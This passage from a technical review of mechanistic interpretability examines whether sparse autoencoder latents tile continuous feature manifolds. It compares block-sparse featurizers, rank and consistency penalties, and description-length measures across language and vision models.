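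A better test would be to interpolate in small steps between the average activations for two nearby points. If the reconstructed part moved gradually across the gap, position would be continuous in this model despite the separate stripes. If it stayed in place and then jumped, the case for discrete states would be much stronger.

### How common manifolds are

The known examples are weak evidence of how much of a dictionary manifolds account for, because researchers mostly began with quantities that have an obvious order or cycle and are easy to write prompts for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* acknowledges that the geometric approach works well for known continuous variables but becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with numbers. Even for line length, the researchers made little progress until they learned from the dictionary's latents which quantities to look for.

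Engels and colleagues searched more broadly, covering all 1,000 clusters of a GPT-2 dictionary. They ranked the clusters by how strongly the activations seemed to need more than one dimension. The three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th, so 25 of the top 28 clusters were something else. They were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable examples. They may have failed to recognise some, their clustering may have been too weak, or most manifolds may have more than two dimensions. There also may not be many interpretable examples to find.

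Three of the 1,000 clusters, or 0.3 per cent, were recognised as circles, but that figure is not an estimate of the share of latents that belong to manifolds. The search also relied on similar directions, which can miss manifolds. The scale of scientific uncertainty was found with a method that doesn't have that weakness, and it wasn't chosen in advance. This makes it more likely that other manifolds remain undiscovered, but we can't tell how many from one new example.

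The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million latents, and ten of them represent the character count. If every manifold used ten latents, it would take about 500,000 manifolds to account for half the dictionary. That seems like a lot of continuous quantities, although a network might represent many that people have no words for.

The number is much smaller if latents tile combinations of quantities. Three quantities with ten ranges each have 1,000 combinations, and 5,000 groups of that size would fill half of the dictionary. The latents that respond to both character count and line width show that some combinations do get their own latents. But a network that represents three quantities separately has three simple features, and the 1,000 latents would come from the way the dictionary divides them. Counting the latents that belong to manifolds therefore also requires deciding how to count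 combinations.

A less biased estimate would start with a random sample of latents from a very wide dictionary. For each one, researchers could find the latents that are active on similar inputs, look for an order among them, and test whether the values in between affect the network. The Ising method could help group the latents, once researchers have tested it on families of discrete features.

### Testing whether a network uses the values in between

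Gupta and colleagues argue that to establish that a network uses a continuous variable, one must show that activations between the known values occur on natural inputs and affect the network's behaviour as intermediate values should. A smooth curve through average activations isn't enough, because one can draw a smooth curve through any set of points.

A gradual change in the output isn't enough to meet the second condition. Suppose researchers move an activation from the average for 50 degrees to the average for 70 and ask the model for the temperature. If the model uses a continuous variable, its answer halfway should be about 60. If it has separate features for 50 and 70, the probability of "50" should fall while that of "70" rises, and "60" should remain unlikely. Both changes can look equally smooth on a plot of probabilities. Bhalla and her co-authors can't easily tell them apart using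 the words they tracked, since each word covers a broad range of temperatures and neighbouring words overlap.

The intervention also has to happen early enough for later layers to process the result. Close to the output, changing the activation changes the probabilities almost directly. When Gupta and her co-authors intervened at layer 2 to move the activation between weekdays, the contrast between slow and fast response grew from layer to layer. They also measured how strongly small changes at each point affect later layers, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each weekday. This held for changes in several directions, so the pattern wasn't only a result of the path they had drawn around the ring.

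The output may consist of separate words, which complicates the test. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from the measured output, the contrast weakened but didn't disappear. They also caution that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably indicate which activations a model normally produces. Numbers, prices or line lengths would make better test cases than weekdays, because the model can give many intermediate answers.

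Comparisons with other changes of the same size are also necessary. Movement towards the next weekday hardly affected the predicted hour, which is informative only because an equally large change in another direction did affect it.

To tell whether the latents are tiles or separate features, researchers would also have to compare their positions on the curve with the places where the model's output changes. They could move along the curve in equal steps and record the output at each one. If the latents match separate features, the output should stay nearly constant around each latent's direction and change quickly between two of them. If they are only tiles, the output should not change in any special way at their boundaries, and the response should be the same whether a dictionary divides the curve into ten parts or twenty.

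The line-length study comes closest to meeting these conditions. Every count occurs in ordinary text, the interventions were in early layers, and a single rotation acts on the whole curve. Character counts are whole numbers, but ten latents cover 150 of them, so each latent's range contains many intermediate values. A useful next experiment would change the count by a few characters within one latent's range and check whether the predicted line break moves by the same amount. The steps can't be too small, because a probe that estimates the count from the activation is typically off by about five characters, which suggests the model's own estimate is imprecise.

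## Changing the dictionary to see whether splitting stops

Changing the dictionary can help show how much of the splitting continuous structures cause, which searching trained models for curves doesn't. If splitting mostly comes from forcing these structures into single directions, a dictionary whose units have several dimensions should need fewer units for the same error. A circle would need only one two-dimensional unit, however finely a standard dictionary divided it. If most features are discrete, the extra dimensions should help little, because a unit for "Lyon" needs only one dimension.

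But a unit with several dimensions can also hold several discrete features, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat", so needing fewer units isn't by itself evidence of manifolds. Counting only the units also favours larger ones. A single unit with as many dimensions as the activation would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. A fair comparison therefore has to include the number of dimensions in each unit.

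### Blocks of directions in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi built such a dictionary, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder. Its units are blocks of r directions, and it works in three steps:

1. For each block, the encoder computes r coordinates, which may be negative.
2. It keeps the s blocks whose coordinates have the greatest overall length and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the remaining coordinates by their directions and adds up the results.

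The sparsity limit applies to blocks, so an active block can use all its coordinates freely. To discourage blocks from using more dimensions than they need, the training loss includes a rank penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ‖D_k E_k‖_*

E_k and D_k are the encoder and decoder matrices of block k. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* adds up a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this penalty can also prevent splitting between blocks. Their theorem covers a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block per input and a small enough λ. Two blocks that shared the sphere would each need all its dimensions, so the loss would include the penalty for those dimensions twice. At the lowest loss, one block therefore handles almost every input.

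The synthetic test in which a tighter limit made TopK latents split a 16-dimensional feature also included blocks. The data had 256 features of different dimensions, four of them active at a time. Both dictionaries had 4,096 directions and the same limit on active coordinates, either 64 or 32. The blocks had 16 directions under the looser limit and eight under the tighter one, and this test left out the rank penalty. The table shows how many directions represented one feature, with each block counted at its full size:

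| Dimensions of the feature | TopK, limit 64 | Blocks, limit 64 | TopK, limit 32 | Blocks, limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 12 | 26 | 16 | 23 | 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 19 | 647 | 17 |

Blocks always look better when compared by number of units, since every feature needs only one or two. But they use more directions than necessary for one-dimensional features, and use far fewer than TopK only for 16-dimensional features under the tighter limit. The errors follow the same pattern. Under the tighter limit, blocks explained 83 per cent of the variance of the 16-dimensional features, compared with 47 per cent for TopK, but only 92 per cent for the one-dimensional features, compared with nearly 100 per cent for TopK.

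On GPT-2, blocks had a larger error than TopK. Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 4,096 six-direction blocks, with 20 blocks active at once, and compared them with TopK dictionaries that had the same 24,576 directions and 120 active latents. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, the blocks recovered 98.7 per cent of GPT-2's performance and TopK recovered 99.6 per cent, so the blocks' shortfall was about three times as large. This is closer to the synthetic result for one-dimensional features than to the one for 16-dimensional features. But it doesn't establish that GPT-2's features are one-dimensional, because 20 active blocks would also be too few for a token with 60 two-dimensional features.

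Blocks did keep related concepts together. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals. Absorption averaged 24 per cent for blocks and at least 46 per cent for the dictionaries of single directions. A classifier limited to six directions correctly identified the member of a family 86 per cent of the time with a block and at most 69 per cent with single latents. For the first letters of words, blocks had about half the absorption of TopK in the main comparison, but more in some other settings.

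There is no continuum between two countries or two animals, so these gains don't depend on the features being continuous. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region. Engels and colleagues had found days, months and years on separate circles in the same model, so this block seems to combine several features.

Counting units can be misleading on real models too. Dalili and Mahdavi selected units in Mistral-7B based on their responses to the names of months, which gave 77 latents from a standard dictionary and only eight blocks from their own. Each latent has one direction and each block has eight, so the two selections contain 77 and 64 directions.

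### One block for every orientation of a curve

Vision models are a more promising place for blocks, because position, orientation and lighting vary continuously. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed three kinds of block-sparse featurizer, which also limit the number of active blocks but have no rank penalty. They derive this approach from a simple probability model. Each block is present with probability π, and its b coordinates are then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. If the activation also contains random noise of variance σ², the most probable coordinates are those that minimise

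½‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active blocks), with λ = σ²·log(((1 − π)/π)·V)

where V is the ball's volume. The penalty is the same wherever a point lies inside its block, so dividing a manifold into regions saves nothing. V grows as R^b, so when R is above 1, a block with more dimensions has to explain more of the activation to be worth activating.

Their clearest example comes from Inception-v1, which has neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and standard latents divide the full circle in the same way. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active at every orientation. As a curve rotated, 59 per cent of the variation in the block's output followed a cycle that repeated every full turn, 18 per cent followed one that repeated every half turn, and 12 per cent followed one that repeated every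 third of a turn. Together, these cycles take six dimensions. When the researchers fed the block a plain circle with added noise, the half-turn and third-turn cycles almost disappeared, so the block wasn't creating them.

This is good evidence that several latents can each cover part of one continuous structure. It may also explain the many similar latents that Michaud and colleagues found in another autoencoder for this model. But the curve experiment measured only how the block responded to images, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the orientations between two latents.

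To find blocks that track lighting in DINOv3, a model that turns images into vectors for other tasks, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun. One block's strength followed the scene's brightness and another responded to cast shadows, whatever the object was. In SDXL, which generates images from text, they set a "pretzel" block to different values and got pretzels with different twists. This shows that position within the block matters, but they didn't check whether a value halfway between two others produces a shape halfway between theirs.

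They also asked how many dimensions a concept has. They gave the DINOv3 blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured their stable rank, which compares the total variation with the variation along the strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a shorter account of the work by Fel, Kowal and Byun, concludes that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional.

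That conclusion depends on the measure. Effective rank gives more weight to weaker directions, and it was about 10 out of 16 for two of the three kinds of featurizer. A block's rank can also exceed the dimension of its feature. In another of Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic tests, blocks matched to one-dimensional features used about seven of their ten dimensions without the rank penalty and about four with it. A block of rank three could therefore hold a three-dimensional concept, three discrete features, or one discrete feature and parts of others.

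### Manifolds that split between two blocks

Blocks reduce splitting but don't end it. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested one of the three kinds of featurizer in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026), using artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. Each input was the sum of four features. The featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active at once, so it had enough blocks and each was large enough for any of the manifolds.

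On average, the best-matching block recovered 77 per cent of a feature's variance. A standard autoencoder of the same size recovered 36 per cent, or up to 65 per cent when the researchers grouped its latents after training. Fel and colleagues had reported 93 to 97 per cent on similar data, after choosing the best settings for each featurizer.

Some manifolds were split between blocks, almost always two. The two blocks captured nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold, rather than covering different regions as tiles would. Different features split in different training runs, and every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so none was too complex for one block.

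Splitting persisted at widths of 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 is exactly the number of features. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and every feature split when eight were active instead of four.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same feature early on, and their directions overlapped for a while before moving apart. They suggest that each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces the blocks' differences. They say they don't fully understand the result, because the two blocks reconstruct the manifold best when active together, which the sparsity limit discourages.

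The rank penalty wouldn't remove these splits. The directions in each block are at right angles and have a fixed length, so the nuclear norm is the same whatever the block represents. Jerpelea and Ananthram instead changed how the featurizer selects blocks. It goes through them from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlap too much with a block it has already chosen. If the overlap between two blocks becomes large enough, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

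These splits seem to come from training, since the data contained no finer features and a single block could hold each manifold. Unlike endless tiling, they usually stop at two. Real vision models may have more of these splits. In DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were divided among several blocks, and they had to disable quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

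A block could also merge up to three straight features, so the researchers tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. If each feature settled in a block of the right size, the sizes would show which features are discrete. But the larger blocks were usually selected because their coordinates had greater overall length, and correcting for size unfairly favored the one-dimensional blocks instead. A correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but training didn't find it.

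### Better training for single directions

Other researchers keep one direction per latent and change the training instead. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, the latents form nested sets, and each set has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If a general latent in the smallest set stayed inactive on inputs covered by a specific latent in a larger set, the smallest set would reconstruct those inputs badly, so training discourages this.

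Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a consistency penalty to ordinary training. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add

ρ²·(‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

to the loss, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions (or zero if it is negative) and z_i lists the strengths of latent i over a batch of inputs. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 200 inputs. One latent for all of them has a norm of √200, about 14, while two latents that take 100 inputs each have norms that add up to 20. An L1 penalty would be 200 in both cases. The consistency penalty therefore favours the single latent, and ρ² keeps it from merging latents that point in unrelated directions.

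Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents with about 100 active. They also tested OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions without considering when the latents are active. The table gives averages over five training runs:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Latents per first letter | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
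| Average cosine with the most similar latent | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Match to the model's original output (maximum 1) | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |

The consistency penalty removed about two thirds of the absorption without worsening the output, so most of the gaps in the BatchTopK dictionary weren't necessary for good reconstruction. The Matryoshka autoencoder removed about four fifths but made the output slightly worse.

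The benefit of Matryoshka training may depend on the model or the settings. Dalili and Mahdavi measured more first-letter absorption on GPT-2 with Matryoshka training (38 per cent) than with TopK (22 per cent).

The evidence on splitting is much weaker. The first-letter test left little room for improvement, since the BatchTopK dictionary had only two or three extra latents across the alphabet, and the difference between the methods was similar to the variation between runs. The lower cosines are also hard to interpret, because the consistency penalty pushes similar latents apart and would do the same to neighbouring tiles on a manifold. A dictionary trained this way could therefore contain few similar latents whether or not the network has manifolds, and the researchers would have to check whether the error on known curves had increased.

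### Counting the bits

Description length makes it possible to compare blocks with single directions without counting a block as one part. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to describe a DINOv3 activation to within a permitted error:

bits = active blocks + coordinates + remaining error + share of the dictionary

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. If k of G blocks are active, this is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k from G. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the coordinates inside those blocks. Each coordinate takes ½·log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the permitted error, so a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the permitted error takes two bits. The last term is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the number of activations it is used for.

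Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which parts of the dictionary are active. In the GPT-2 comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi, specifying 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,090 bits, while specifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 180. Both dictionaries then have 120 coordinates to describe. If the features are discrete, many coordinates in an active block are of little use, so we have to weigh the saving against a larger remaining error. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't calculate the total.

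Fel and colleagues compared block sizes on DINOv3 by the length of the descriptions they gave. They allowed an error of 20 per cent, which hardly affects how well the model classifies images. The type of featurizer they used most gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the type with a separate encoder and decoder, which is closest to a standard autoencoder, the best size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as blocks or better. The researchers consider only the general direction of the effect reliable, because the differences near the best size were small.

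The comparison may also overstate the advantage of blocks. Fel and colleagues varied the block size while keeping the number of units and the number of active units fixed, so the single-direction dictionaries had fewer directions and fewer active coordinates. A stricter test would compare the best single-direction dictionary at any setting with the best block dictionary. The first term also treats every combination of units as equally likely. Some latents are far more common than others, and related ones are often active together, so a code that used these patterns would describe single latents in fewer bits.

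As the dictionaries got wider, the best block size shrank, and so did the improvement in reconstruction from using blocks. This could be evidence against wide dictionaries mostly adding tiles, since tiling might make blocks more useful with width. But Fel and colleagues point out that a wide dictionary can cover a manifold with several small blocks, so tiling could also shrink the improvement.

None of these studies makes the full comparison for a language model, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly. Even if blocks clearly shortened the description there, part of the question would remain open. The length needed to describe the coordinates depends only on how widely they vary, so seven separate weekdays in a plane take as long to describe as a full circle with the same spread. A shorter description would therefore show that certain directions belong together,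 but not that the values between the weekdays mean anything.
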